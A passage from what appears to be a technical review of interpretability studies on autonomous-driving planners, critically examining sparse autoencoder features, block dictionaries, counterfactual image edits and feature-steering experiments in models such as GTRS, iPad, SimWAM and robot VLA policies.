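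### The rear camera that iPad ignores

Researchers can sometimes find a problem without naming any features. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera image from iPad's input, none of the feature activations changed. They also found no measurable gradient from the prediction to that camera. This is strong evidence that iPad doesn't use its rear view, which a human driver would need for a lane change.

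They suggest that the planner didn't need the camera for its training data, and that other models trained on NAVSIM may ignore it too. Another possible explanation is the planner's design. According to Guo and colleagues, iPad takes features from a camera image only around the points where a candidate path would appear. Nearly all useful paths lead forwards, so they would hardly ever appear in the rear view. If this is the reason, adding training scenes with fast cars approaching from behind wouldn't be enough, because the planner still wouldn't use that part of the image.

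### Removing features 177, 59 and 71

In their last experiment, the researchers tried to improve GTRS by setting features 177, 59 and 71 to zero in every scene. Circuit analysis had indicated that feature 177 had a negative influence on several heads. Features 59 and 71 correlated closely with it and also influenced several heads. The table shows the benchmark's scores for the paths the planner selected, not the planner's own predictions.

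| Measure | With SAE | Three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score (EPDMS) | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Ego progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The overall score rose by 0.096, but part of this only made up for the drop caused by inserting the SAE. Compared with the original planner, which scored 0.524, the gain is 0.069, or 13%.

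The edited planner drives more cautiously. In the examples shown, it replaces risky paths that make fast progress with slower ones that stay in the lane. The overall score can rise even though progress fell by 16%, because leaving the road lowers the score more than driving slowly does. If we put the average scores into the original PDMS formula and assume perfect comfort, the product of the collision and drivable-area scores rises from 0.68 to 0.85, while the weighted average that includes progress falls only from 0.81 to 0.79.

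We can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain depends on these particular features, because Motzkus and Bernhard don't report removing three random features for comparison. Their comparison of dictionaries shows that the score can change a lot even without editing any features. Inserting the largest SAE raised the EPDMS from 0.524 to 0.552, although it only reconstructed the hidden state slightly inaccurately. Inserting the SAE with 128 features lowered the score to 0.418.

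A simpler way to make GTRS more cautious would be to give its predicted progress score less weight when it chooses a path. GTRS already predicts progress separately, so this requires no SAE. If this reweighting gave the same trade-off between progress and safety as adjusting the SAE features, the features would have added little to the developers' control over the planner.

Before the edit, the planner was also unusually poor at staying in the drivable area. It left the area in about a quarter of the scenes, compared with about an eighth after the edit. Li and colleagues report drivable-area scores of at least 95% for their versions of GTRS on difficult recorded scenes, and about 89% to 91% on synthetic continuations of those scenes. The setups may differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the edit may partly repair a fault that is much smaller in the published versions of GTRS.

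The gain may also be overstated, because the researchers may have used the same scenes to choose the three features and to measure the improvement. They report the scores on the "NAVSIM evaluation dataset" but don't mention separate scenes for the circuit analysis. They held out entire drives to test their linear probes, and doing the same here would show whether the improvement carries over to new drives.

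Motzkus and Bernhard don't name any of the three features. They chose the features for their effect on the scores, so they could change the planner's behaviour without knowing what the features represent. An engineer could use the edit to make the planner more cautious, but couldn't explain to a safety assessor what information the planner had lost. The edit may have removed a harmful bias towards speed, or something the planner needs in rare situations, such as a cue to clear a junction quickly. Examining the scenes in which feature 177 is active, especially those where removing it made the chosen path worse, would help distinguish these possibilities.

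## Edited camera images as a test of feature meanings

Researchers can also test what a feature responds to by changing one thing in the scene and rerunning the model. Gagvani and colleagues at Purdue University edited an end-to-end planner's camera images, for example by turning a green traffic light red, and recorded which SAE features changed. They also raised individual features directly and measured whether the planner braked.

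### One query vector and fifty candidate paths

The planner receives an image from one front camera, four seconds of the vehicle's own past motion, and a route intent (left, right or straight). A linear layer combines the past motion (96 numbers) and the intent (3 numbers) into a query vector of 384 numbers. Four transformer blocks then update this query with information from the image. The planner uses the final query to produce 50 candidate five-second paths. It predicts the ADE of each path and chooses the path with the lowest predicted ADE.

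This design addresses a known weakness of planning benchmarks. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that a planner can match the best results on nuScenes using only its own vehicle's state, so a good score doesn't prove that a planner uses the camera. Gagvani and colleagues supply past motion and intent only through the query, so that the planner has to combine them with the image inside the transformer.

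They trained the planner on data from *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo dataset of 4,021 driving segments chosen for rare and difficult situations. The planner's average error on the validation data was 1.40 m, compared with 1.48 m for a version of GTRS that they retrained on the same data.

The researchers trained a separate SAE on the query after each of the four blocks. They mostly analyse the last SAE, because the planner produces its paths directly from the query after the final block. The dictionary has 384 features, the same as the query's dimension, and 24 are active at a time.

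### Four clusters that match the route intent

Gagvani and colleagues first grouped features that tend to be active in the same scenes. They kept the 258 features that fired in between 0.5% and 50% of the validation scenes and linked two features if their on-off patterns had a correlation of at least 0.35. This produced four clusters containing 161 features in total. They described each cluster using the 50 scenes that activated it most. Speed and braking are measured in standard deviations from the average over all validation scenes.

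| Cluster | Features | Route intent in top 50 scenes | Speed | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, straight | 64 | Straight | −1.04 | −0.52 |
| Left turn | 36 | Left | −1.07 | +2.00 |
| Fast, straight | 34 | Straight | +0.98 | −0.30 |
| Right turn | 27 | Right | −1.04 | +1.12 |

They then assigned every validation scene to its most active cluster and labeled each cluster with the most common route intent among its scenes. The label matched the scene's intent in 98.3% of scenes, with 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. The clusters are fairly stable, since a different clustering method gave 94.3% of the features the same label.

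The overall accuracy of 98.3% is high partly because most scenes show straight driving. The paper doesn't state the share, but the three accuracies can only average 98.3% if between 78% and 89% of the scenes are straight, so always guessing "straight" would be right about 78% to 89% of the time. With equal numbers of each intent, the clusters would be right 93% of the time, still far better than guessing.

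A more serious problem, which also affects Taş and Wagner's probes, is that the network receives both quantities as inputs. Route intent goes straight into the query, and the past motion contains the vehicle's speed. Repeating the clustering on the initial query, which contains no image information, would help show what the transformer blocks add.

This also affects the names, because a feature in the "left turn" cluster may only mean that the navigation system issued a left-turn command, whether or not the planner has found a road on the left.

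### How much of the variation comes from the image

Gagvani and colleagues address this problem by measuring how much the features depend on each input. They took 9,000 validation images and ran each with all three route intents and two artificial histories, one for a stationary vehicle and one for a vehicle moving steadily at 5.96 m/s. This gave 54,000 sets of feature activations. For image *i*, intent *r* and history *p*, an analysis of variance splits the activation of a feature into

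$$z_{irp} = m + A_i + B_r + C_p + (AB)_{ir} + (AC)_{ip} + (BC)_{rp} + (ABC)_{irp}$$

Here *m* is the average activation, and A, B and C are the separate effects of the image, intent and history. The remaining terms are interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another.

Suppose a feature has the value 4 when the light is red and the intent is straight, and 0 when the light is red and the intent is a left turn, or when the light is green. Its variance splits equally among the image, the intent and their interaction. A feature for "red light on the planned route" would therefore get only a third of its variance from the image alone, even though it is nonzero only when the light is red.

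The researchers added up the variance over all the features:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Intent | 26.1% |
| Ego history | 24.0% |
| Intent and history together | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image and intent together | 7.2% |
| Image and history together | 6.9% |
| All three together | 4.4% |

The image accounts for 14.3% on its own and another 18.5% through interactions. Both shares would be zero if the features merely copied the intent and past motion, so the researchers are right that visual information reaches the features. But the other 67% comes from intent and past motion alone, which supports the suspicion that the clusters mainly reflect those two inputs.

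The exact shares depend on the test conditions. The test uses each intent equally often, although most real scenes are straight, and it includes only two histories. Some combinations are also unrealistic, such as an instruction to turn left where there is no road.

The SAE may cause some of the interaction. It keeps only the 24 strongest features, so if a left-turn intent activates several strong ones, they can push out a feature that responds to the image. This could happen even if the planner just added the intent and image information together.

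We also can't tell from these shares what any particular feature responds to in the image. The 14.3% could come from traffic lights and pedestrians, or from brightness and weather.

### Changing only the traffic light

Gagvani and colleagues edit camera images in three steps. An object detector lists what is in the image. A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, then proposes at most one edit from a fixed list, and an image editor carries it out. This produced 615 edited images from 1,000 validation scenes, including 193 in which a green light turns red, 95 in which a red light turns green, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign.

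They ran the planner on the original and edited images, keeping the past motion and intent the same. Any change in the features must therefore come from the image, which avoids the main problem with the clusters. In one scene, turning the light red strongly changed a few features and switched the chosen path from driving on to stopping. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the path.

The paper shows these path changes in selected scenes but gives no average for each type of edit. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) offers a useful reference scale for such averages by comparing the path change after removing an object with the change after blanking the cameras.

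The edits can also change more than they should. Gagvani and colleagues show one failed edit in which the editor added an oddly placed stop sign, distorted the scene and deleted parked cars. A feature that changed in that scene might be responding to the missing cars. In another failed edit, the editor put the pedestrian on the pavement, away from the vehicle's path. The researchers calculate each feature's response from "successful edits" but don't say how they judged success or how many edits failed.

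Other studies of driving models checked their edits more strictly. For *SparseWAM* (2026), two annotators inspected every edited image for unwanted changes and rejected 1.82% of the initial edits. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) removed pedestrians from real camera images and checked every edit with an object detector. A detector can confirm that the pedestrian is gone, but it may miss a distorted road or a change in lighting.

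Gagvani's existing edits could also help show whether a feature represents a red light or responds to traces left by the image editor. A red-light feature should rise when an edit turns a green light red and fall when an edit turns a red light green, while a feature that responds to editing traces would probably change in the same direction both times. The paper doesn't report this comparison for individual features.

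### Do the features that respond to a stop sign cause braking?

If a feature represents a reason to stop, adding a stop sign should raise it, and raising it directly should make the planner brake. Gagvani and colleagues measured both effects. For edit type *e* and feature *i*, the response to the image is

$$x_{e,i} = \frac{\text{mean of } (z_i^{\text{edited}} - z_i^{\text{original}})}{\sigma_i}$$

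where σ_i is the standard deviation of the feature over the validation scenes. The steering effect is

$$y_i = \frac{\text{mean of } (\beta_i^{\text{raised}} - \beta^{\text{unchanged}})}{\sigma_\beta}$$

where β is the average braking along the chosen path and σ_β is its standard deviation. They measured y_i in the scenes where the feature was already most active.

For the features that responded most to the three edits that should make the vehicle stop, x and y had the same sign in 61% of cases and a correlation of 0.172. The researchers call this relationship consistently positive and conclude that features responding to the edits also tend to produce the expected braking.

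The tendency is very weak. With a correlation of 0.172, the response to an edit accounts for about 3% of the variance in the steering effect (0.172² ≈ 0.03). The agreement in sign is also hard to judge without a baseline. If 70% of the image responses and 70% of the steering effects were positive, and the two were independent, their signs would agree 58% of the time. Shuffling the features would give the right baseline, but the paper doesn't report this.

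In their limitations section, Gagvani and colleagues call the agreement "moderate in magnitude" and acknowledge that some features that respond to the image don't have a clear effect on braking. They also warn that imperfect edits may cause mistakes about what a feature represents. Noisy edits would weaken the correlation even if the features did represent reasons to stop. The two measurements also come from different scenes. A stop-sign feature is probably most active when the vehicle is already braking for a stop sign, so raising it further in those scenes may have little effect.

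Another possibility is that features that detect something often don't control the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found this in two language models. They scored each feature on how closely it matched the words that activated it and on how well raising it promoted the expected words. Few features scored highly on both. The features that detected something were mostly in the early layers, and those that controlled the output were mostly in the late ones.

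If the planner is similar, the last block is a poor place to look for a traffic-light detector. The researchers already have SAEs for the three earlier blocks, so they could repeat the comparison there.

In the paper's appendix, Gagvani and colleagues also analyzed 270 features in unedited scenes. They calculated how closely each feature's activation followed braking in ordinary driving, then compared this with the effect of raising the feature. The correlation between the two was 0.434, higher than for the edits. For sideways movement it was 0.686, but the rank correlation was only 0.349, so a few features with large effects probably account for much of the higher figure.

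Even so, the features with the strongest effects would be difficult to name from their clusters. Feature 137 increases braking most reliably. Raising it increased braking in every tested scene, by an average of 0.715 standard deviations. But it belongs to the "fast, straight" cluster, whose top scenes have slightly less braking than average. It may represent a high speed that the planner should reduce, or its effect may be large because a fast vehicle has more speed to lose. Feature 326, which has the most reliable effect on sideways movement, belongs to no cluster, even though there are clusters for left and right turns.

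### An adapter that reads the features

Gagvani and colleagues also used the SAE features to improve the planner. Its scoring stage often fails to choose the best of the 50 candidate paths. They trained a small adapter network that uses the SAE features, each path and its original score to predict the error in that score. Adding the predicted error to the score changes which path the planner chooses but not the candidates themselves.

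The adapter reduced the planner's ADE by 3.44%, or about 5 cm. As controls, the researchers replaced the SAE features with either the raw query or the output of an encoder of the same design that was randomly initialized and trained jointly with the adapter. In the table, rank 1 is the candidate path closest to the recorded one.

| Adapter input | Reduction in ADE | Average rank of chosen path |
|---|---|---|
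| No adapter | – | 16.7 |
| Raw query | 2.74% | 16.2 |
| Random encoder, trained with the adapter | 2.86% | 16.1 |
| SAE features | 3.44% | 15.6 |

The raw query gives 80% of the improvement, so most of it doesn't depend on the SAE. The SAE's advantage is about 1 cm over the raw query and slightly less over the random encoder. The paper doesn't report repeated training runs, so we can't tell whether differences this small would persist with another random seed.

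Gagvani and colleagues conclude that the SAE makes relevant information easier to use. If the advantage is real, this is a reasonable reading, because the SAE calculates its features from the query and can't add information to it. But the SAE also rescales the query before encoding it, and the rescaling alone might help the adapter.

A fixed random encoder would be a further control. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on language models, random baselines also identified concepts from a few features almost as well as trained SAEs did (0.69 against 0.72). If a fixed random encoder also worked well in the planner, the advantage would come from using a sparse code rather than from the features the SAE had learned.

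As with the features removed from GTRS, an improvement doesn't reveal what any feature represents.

### Features tied to single episodes in robot policies

Gagvani and colleagues adapted their SAE method from work on robots. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. They asked whether each feature represented something general, such as grasping an object, or a memorised episode from the training data.

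They labelled 30 features by hand for each of two datasets and trained a simple classifier to sort the rest. The classifier uses four statistics, including the share of episodes in which a feature fires and how often it switches on during an episode. The table gives the results for one layer of each model. The two versions of π0.5 differ in the data used for their final training.

| Model | Training data | Active features | General | Memorised |
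|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO, 40 simulated tasks | 2,044 | 32 | 98.4% |
| π0.5 | DROID, varied real scenes | 2,046 | 104 | 94.9% |
| OpenVLA | LIBERO | 1,775 | 8 | 99.5% |

Swann and colleagues think larger and more varied datasets lead to more general features. That is plausible, but the two datasets also have different classifiers, which may explain some of the difference.

The classifier probably underestimates the number of general features. One feature fires when the robot grasps a lid, whatever the lid's material or location. The classifier labels this feature as memorised because lids are rare in the data and the feature stays active throughout the episode. The hand labels also depended partly on the statistics that the classifier uses, so its accuracy of at least 96.7% on those labels is weak evidence that it is reliable.

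A memorised feature can still be easy to interpret. Swann and colleagues could interpret 79% of a random sample of 120 features, but some of these represent only a particular scene. A feature for "the chess set in this office" has a clear meaning but doesn't help explain what the robot will do elsewhere.

The same problem could affect the driving planner. Its training and validation data contain 522,023 images from at most 4,021 driving segments, or about 130 images per segment. The 50 scenes used to describe a cluster could therefore all come from one drive, such as a long wait at a junction. Gagvani and colleagues don't report how many drives these scenes come from. Counting the drives would be an easy check, as would describing each cluster using only one scene per drive.

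Some of the general robot features passed a stronger test than the driving features have. Swann and colleagues took a feature that is normally active when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp, and raised it while the robot ran in simulation. In three tasks, the robot moved to the object and hovered above it without picking it up. Raising a feature associated with carrying an object made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. These behaviours fit the proposed names well, but the researchers chose the features for their clear meaning. They also report that many features with equally clear meanings had little or no predictable effect.

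Letting the robot act on its own outputs can also reveal problems that don't show up in single predictions. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced a hidden state in OpenVLA with an SAE reconstruction that explained 99.9% of its variance. The robot's success rate fell from 68% to zero because small errors accumulated from one action to the next. In π0.5, similar replacements hardly affected the success rate.

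Gagvani and colleagues tested their planner only on recorded drives, where its choices don't affect the next image. If raising a feature adds a little braking to one prediction, a real car might come smoothly to a stop, or the planner might correct for the braking a moment later.

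## Scoring learned features against labelled road scenes

In the SAE studies of Wayformer, GTRS and iPad, the researchers had no labelled list of concepts, so they looked at the scenes that activated each feature and proposed a name for it. *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fixed list of concepts, including cars, roads and traffic lights, and scores learned features on how closely they match labels for these concepts in new images.

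### Three planners that learn from video

A driving world model predicts how a traffic scene will develop, often by generating the next few seconds of camera video. Tao and colleagues studied three such models. All three also plan a path for their own vehicle, so they are planners, but they use video in different ways:

- Xia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveLaW*, pass the hidden states of a video generator to a separate planner.
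- Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DriveWAM*, use one transformer for both tasks. It first generates the future video and then the actions that fit it.
- Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SimWAM*, use video prediction only during training. On the road, SimWAM plans directly from the current front-camera image, the vehicle's own state and a navigation command.

Tao and colleagues recorded hidden states at three layers of each model and trained seven kinds of dictionary on each layer. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are averages over these nine layers. Each model has one hidden state per image patch, so a feature's activations form a coarse map of the image, with 12 rows and 21 columns for SimWAM. Such a map can be laid over the outline of a car to measure the overlap. This wasn't possible with the Wayformer SAE because its input was a single vector for the whole scene.

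### How the labels were made

The labelled dataset, EARS-Graph, contains 300 front-camera images from 50 drives in Boston, Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore. It represents each image as a graph whose nodes include lanes, vehicles and traffic lights, and whose edges are relations such as "ahead of".

Most of the labels came from models and geometric rules. Object detectors drew boxes around vehicles and traffic lights, and an existing map supplied the lanes. Another model estimated where vehicles stood on the ground, and fixed rules turned these positions into relations. A classifier used the preceding images to label cars as moving or stationary. People later checked some of the graphs, but the scores use the uncorrected versions. If the detector missed a car, a feature that correctly responded to it would get a lower score.

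The researchers used 232 images from 40 drives to choose features and fit thresholds, and 66 images from nine other drives to test them. They excluded the remaining two images. Keeping each drive on one side of the split prevents a feature from scoring well just because it responds to a particular street. However, the researchers saw results on the test images during development, and these influenced choices such as combining trucks and buses into "large vehicles", so the test was not fully independent.

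Of the eleven tasks, four test whether a single feature can locate cars, large vehicles, roads or traffic lights. Five concern relations, such as whether one car is ahead of another or in the same lane. The last two concern states, namely whether a light is red or green and whether a car is stationary or moving.

### Features with more than one direction

An SAE feature has one direction in the hidden state and can only vary in strength. Tao and colleagues compare such features with blocks, which are groups of directions that switch on and off together. In their main experiments, a block has four directions:

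$$\text{SAE feature: } z\,d \qquad\qquad \text{block: } z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + z_3 d_3 + z_4 d_4$$

The length of the vector (z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄) indicates how strongly the block is active, and its direction can carry further information. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) gives the example of a whole colour circle that activates as one unit.

"Car" might need several directions for a similar reason. Suppose a network represents a car's heading θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. A two-dimensional block covers every car, since the vector's length is always 1, and the position on the circle gives the heading. An SAE feature along the first axis is strongest for cars with θ = 0 and zero for cars at right angles to them. The SAE would need several features to cover the circle, such as "car seen from behind" and "car seen from the left", and none of them would mean just "car".

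*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which introduced these block dictionaries, found this kind of splitting in the image-recognition model InceptionV1. Each SAE feature for curved lines responded to a narrow range of orientations, while a single block responded to all of them. In another image model, DINOv3, the average block used about three dimensions even when it had 16 available. These results come from general image models, so they don't establish how many dimensions "car" has in a planner.

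Rotating the axes inside a block doesn't change its output, so a single coordinate such as z₁ has no fixed meaning. The same is true of the latent axes of a variational autoencoder. A researcher can name the whole block but needs another method to find meaningful directions inside it. Fel and colleagues use PCA.

### How well single units locate objects

In what follows, a unit is either one SAE feature or one block. For each concept, Tao and colleagues chose the unit and threshold that worked best on the fitting images. They then marked every patch in the test images where that unit exceeded its threshold and compared the marked area with the label:

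$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

TP is the area the unit marks correctly, FP is the area it marks wrongly, and FN is the area it misses. A perfect match scores 1.

For relations and states, the researchers fitted a linear readout to the hidden states reconstructed by the whole dictionary, rather than using single units. They first averaged these reconstructed states over the labelled region of each car or light. The table shows the results for dictionaries trained on 68,538 scenes. The relations column averages the scores for the five relation tasks.

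| Dictionary | Directions per unit | Variance explained | Best single unit (F1) | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 1 | 68.0% | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 1 | 66.8% | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Archetypal SAE | 1 | 63.8% | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Vanilla blocks | 4 | 75.1% | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Grassmannian blocks | 4 | 74.4% | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Spatial blocks | 4 | 75.5% | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Spatial blocks, mixed size | 1, 2 or 4 | 74.7% | 0.34 | 0.73 |

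With dictionaries trained on only 800 scenes, the single-unit scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.32 and the relation scores from 0.70 to 0.74.

Even the best units therefore match the four concepts poorly on average. An F1 of 0.18 can come from a unit that marks a tenth of the car area and nothing else, or from one that marks all the car area plus nine times as much other area. "Part of a car" might be a good name for the first unit, but the second needs a much broader name. Reporting precision and recall separately would distinguish them.

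The scores also don't penalize a "car" unit for firing all over an empty road, because Tao and colleagues test each concept only on images that contain it.

The case for blocks is weaker than the argument about car headings suggests. Blocks clearly beat the ordinary SAE, but the Matryoshka SAE, which also has one direction per unit, locates the concepts about as well as blocks do. Blocks also reconstruct the hidden states better, partly because they use more numbers. Every dictionary can use up to 64 units per patch, which gives an SAE up to 64 numbers and blocks of four up to 256. The researchers trained each dictionary with only one random seed, so the differences among the block designs are too small to rank them, and the researchers say that small differences in rank need confirmation.

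### Scores for each concept

The scores behind the averages differ greatly between concepts. The next table covers all eleven tasks for spatial blocks trained on 800 scenes. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each of the two possible answers, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Task | Measure | Score | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate road | F1 | 0.65 | 65 images |
| Locate cars | F1 | 0.32 | 57 images |
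| Locate large vehicles | F1 | 0.23 | 36 images |
| Locate traffic lights | F1 | 0.05 | 10 images |
| Car to the left of another | Balanced accuracy | 0.95 | 120 pairs |
| Car ahead of another | Balanced accuracy | 0.84 | 130 pairs |
| Two cars in the same lane | Balanced accuracy | 0.78 | 54 pairs |
| Car in a given lane | Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 582 pairs |
| Car ahead in the same lane | F1 | 0.36 | 46 pairs, 5 positive |
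| Stationary or moving car | Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 202 cars |
| Red or green light | Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 17 lights |

Roads have the highest score, but they are also easy to match by chance. If a concept covers a share *p* of the image, marking the whole image gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). That is 0.46 for a road that fills 30% of the image but only 0.10 for cars that fill 5%, so the car unit's 0.32 may be the more impressive result.

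The spatial design lets an active block contribute to neighbouring patches, which suits large continuous surfaces such as roads. Adding it raised the road score from 0.58 to 0.65 but hardly changed the scores for cars and large vehicles.

The coarse grid makes a high score for traffic lights almost impossible. DriveWAM's grid has 8 rows and 14 columns, so each patch of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image covers about 137 by 135 pixels. A traffic light of 30 by 80 pixels fills 13% of one patch, so a unit that marked only that patch would have an F1 of 0.23. The score of 0.05 is still poor, but it's weak evidence that the planners lack a traffic-light concept, especially with only ten test images.

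### Information without a matching unit

The single-unit scores of 0.17 to 0.35 are not directly comparable with the relation scores of 0.70 to 0.74, so the difference doesn't show that the planners represent relations better than objects. Four of the five relation scores are balanced accuracies, for which guessing gives 0.5. The relation readouts also receive the locations of the cars, which the single units have to locate themselves.

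A readout may need little more than those locations to predict some relations. Hidden states in image transformers usually carry information about where each patch lies. A car further left on the road normally appears further left in the image, so a readout could score well on "left of" by comparing two image positions. The 0.95 for this task therefore doesn't show that the planner computes the relation or uses it.

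Comparing dictionaries with each other avoids the problem of scales. The Matryoshka SAE's best units locate the concepts much better than the ordinary SAE's (0.34 against 0.24), but its relation score is slightly lower. Across all seven dictionaries in the first table, the single-unit scores differ by up to 0.14 and the relation scores by only 0.02. The dictionaries preserve about the same information on relations but divide up the hidden state differently.

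A network can contain information about a concept even if no single unit represents it. Suppose ten units each respond only to a different tenth of the car area. Each has an F1 of 0.18, but together they locate every car perfectly. A researcher who finds "same lane" with a linear probe shouldn't expect to find a single unit that represents it.

Tao and colleagues report an overall score that averages all eleven tasks and ranges from 0.50 to 0.59. Seven of the tasks use the complete reconstruction, so their scores would be the same if the dictionary divided it into units differently. A dictionary could therefore have a respectable overall score even if a person could not name any of its units.

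### Better reconstruction, worse agreement

Researchers often choose between dictionaries by how accurately each one reconstructs the hidden state. Fel and colleagues point out that this accuracy can't determine which dictionary is best, because it improves whenever the dictionary is larger, more units are allowed to be active, or the blocks have more dimensions.

Tao and colleagues' results include a clear counterexample:

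| Training scenes | Dictionary | Variance explained | Best single unit (F1) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Ordinary SAE | 59.3% | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 800 | Matryoshka SAE | 57.4% | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 68,538 | Ordinary SAE | 68.0% | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| 68,538 | Matryoshka SAE | 66.8% | 0.34 | 0.57 |

The Matryoshka SAE reconstructs less accurately in both cases but agrees better with the labels. During training, its first 128 features have to reconstruct the hidden state by themselves, then the first 384, and so on up to 4,096. This probably pushes the first features to represent broad, common things such as cars instead of fragments of them. With more training data, the ordinary SAE reconstructed more accurately, but its units didn't get better at locating objects.

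Reconstruction still matters. The archetypal SAE did worst on both reconstruction and single-unit location, while blocks did well on both. Removing the step in which spatial blocks correct their first reconstruction lowered both kinds of score.

All seven dictionaries are trained. Without a near-random one for comparison, like those of Korznikov and colleagues, we can't tell how much of the agreement comes from training. The best of 4,096 random features might also overlap somewhat with roads or cars.

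### Two edits that avoided simulated collisions

Agreement with labels can't show that a planner uses a unit, so Tao and colleagues also edited blocks in SimWAM. They took two scenes in which SimWAM's planned path led to a collision in simulation, and picked blocks that ranked highly for locating cars or roads. They added only the decoded change to the original hidden states, as Swann, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) had done with robot models in *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers*.

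| | Box truck | Delivery truck |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 460, layer 15 | 952, layer 7 |
| Concept it locates | Cars (F1 0.38) | Roads (F1 0.69) |
| Edit | Add a direction within the block | Remove the block |
| Smallest gap to another vehicle, before and after | 0.15 m, 1.25 m | 0.37 m, 1.79 m |
| Delay on the route | 0.48 s | 0.38 s |
| Size of edit relative to original activations | 10.34 times | 2.54 times |

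Both edited plans avoided the collision and passed the simulator's other driving checks in three runs with different random noise. This confirms that the edits affect the planned path, but it is weaker evidence that "car" and "road" are the right names.

The researchers fitted the direction on another scene to slow the vehicle without moving it sideways, and adding it in the box-truck scene had that effect. Three random directions within the same block failed to prevent the collision, so the choice of direction matters. We don't know whether the choice of block matters. If a slowing direction fitted in a block for buildings worked equally well, the original block's link with cars would be irrelevant. The edit also worked when the researchers applied it outside the part of the image that showed the truck, which makes it harder to interpret as making the truck easier for the planner to detect.

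The size of this edit is another problem. Its norm is more than ten times that of the original activations, so the planner received hidden states far from any that occurred in training. Slower driving under those conditions may not show how the block works in ordinary scenes.

The evidence for block 952 is better. In 122 other scenes, it was more active when vehicles covered less of the lane ahead. The rank correlation was 0.64, which fell to 0.45 after the researchers adjusted for the drive and for how much of the image the lanes, roads and vehicles filled. "Clear road ahead" may therefore be a better name than "road". Removing a signal that the road is clear should make a planner more careful, and the edited vehicle did slow down and give the truck more room.

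However, one of three random rotations of the same block's contribution also avoided the collision. Removing one block can change the activations by 2.54 times their own size because the blocks' contributions partly cancel. In one dimension, for example, block 952 might contribute 2.54 and the other blocks a combined −1.54, for a total of 1. Removing block 952 would leave −1.54, so the edit also exposes the signals that block 952 had been cancelling.

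Tao and colleagues say they found these edits through exploratory searches. They started with 96 candidate blocks for SimWAM, varied the strength, direction and image region of the edits, and kept those that prevented a collision. If only 2% of arbitrary edits would avoid a given collision and outcomes were independent, trying one edit for each of the 96 blocks would have an 86% chance of producing at least one success.

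Extending the search to 16 collisions, eight from SimWAM and eight from DriveLaW, gave more mixed results. In 11 cases, the chosen edits prevented the collision in all three runs, but the planner passed every driving check in all three runs in only six cases. The 16 cases cover only 13 distinct scenes, all from the data used to train the dictionaries. The simulation also follows a single four-second plan while other vehicles keep to their recorded paths. Applying the same edits to thousands of ordinary scenes would show whether they improve the planner or only change how it drives.

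### Looking for the word "bus"

Besides the work of Motzkus and Gagvani, Tao and colleagues list one other driving study, *What Do They See?* by Panda and colleagues. They removed 3,062 objects, one at a time, from camera images of 210 scenes and reran the planner Alpamayo 1. This planner contains a language model, so they could also use the logit lens to check whether its hidden states pointed to the names of the objects. The logit lens applies a language model's output layer to an earlier hidden state to see which words that state makes most likely.

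If the planner represented a bus by something close to the word "bus", removing the bus should make that word less probable. When the researchers removed the bus, the probabilities changed by only about 0.00001, and "bus" became slightly more probable. They conclude that the planner doesn't represent objects' identities as words at any layer.

The model may still have a concept of a bus, because the logit lens finds a concept only if its direction matches the one that the output layer uses for the word. Removing a bus changed the hidden states in the later layers of the language model and moved the planned path by 0.66 m on average, compared with 0.35 m for a car. The change in hidden states might reflect "bus", "large object" or "blocked view", and a linear probe or a dictionary would be better than the logit lens for finding out which.

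The study also found that explanations of single plans were unstable. When the researchers repeated the test with three random seeds, only 40% of a scene's three most influential objects stayed in the top three. Part of this instability may come from the set-up, because they gave the planner a single still image and blanked out its other cameras.

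## Verbal explanations: words inside the predictor and reasoning text beside it

People name SAE features and blocks after training, by comparing them with scenes or labels. Some researchers instead build words into the model. A predictor can use a short description of the future as its latent code, so every factor has a name from the start. Many recent planners contain a language model that writes its reasoning, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is crossing", before the planner outputs a path. The text alone doesn't show whether this reasoning influenced the path.

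### A latent code of sixteen words

In *Trajectory Prediction with Linguistic Representations*, Kuo, Huang and colleagues (2021) built a predictor whose latent code is a short sentence. Its vocabulary has 16 tokens, including "TurnLeft", "SlowDown", "LaneKeep" and "Yield", which refers to another road user by number.

An encoder first summarises the observed tracks and the lane centre lines in a vector h₀. A second network then writes the sentence one token at a time, each depending on h₀ and the tokens before it:

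$$p(w_1, \dots, w_M \mid h_0) = \prod_{m=1}^{M} p(w_m \mid w_1, \dots, w_{m-1}, h_0)$$

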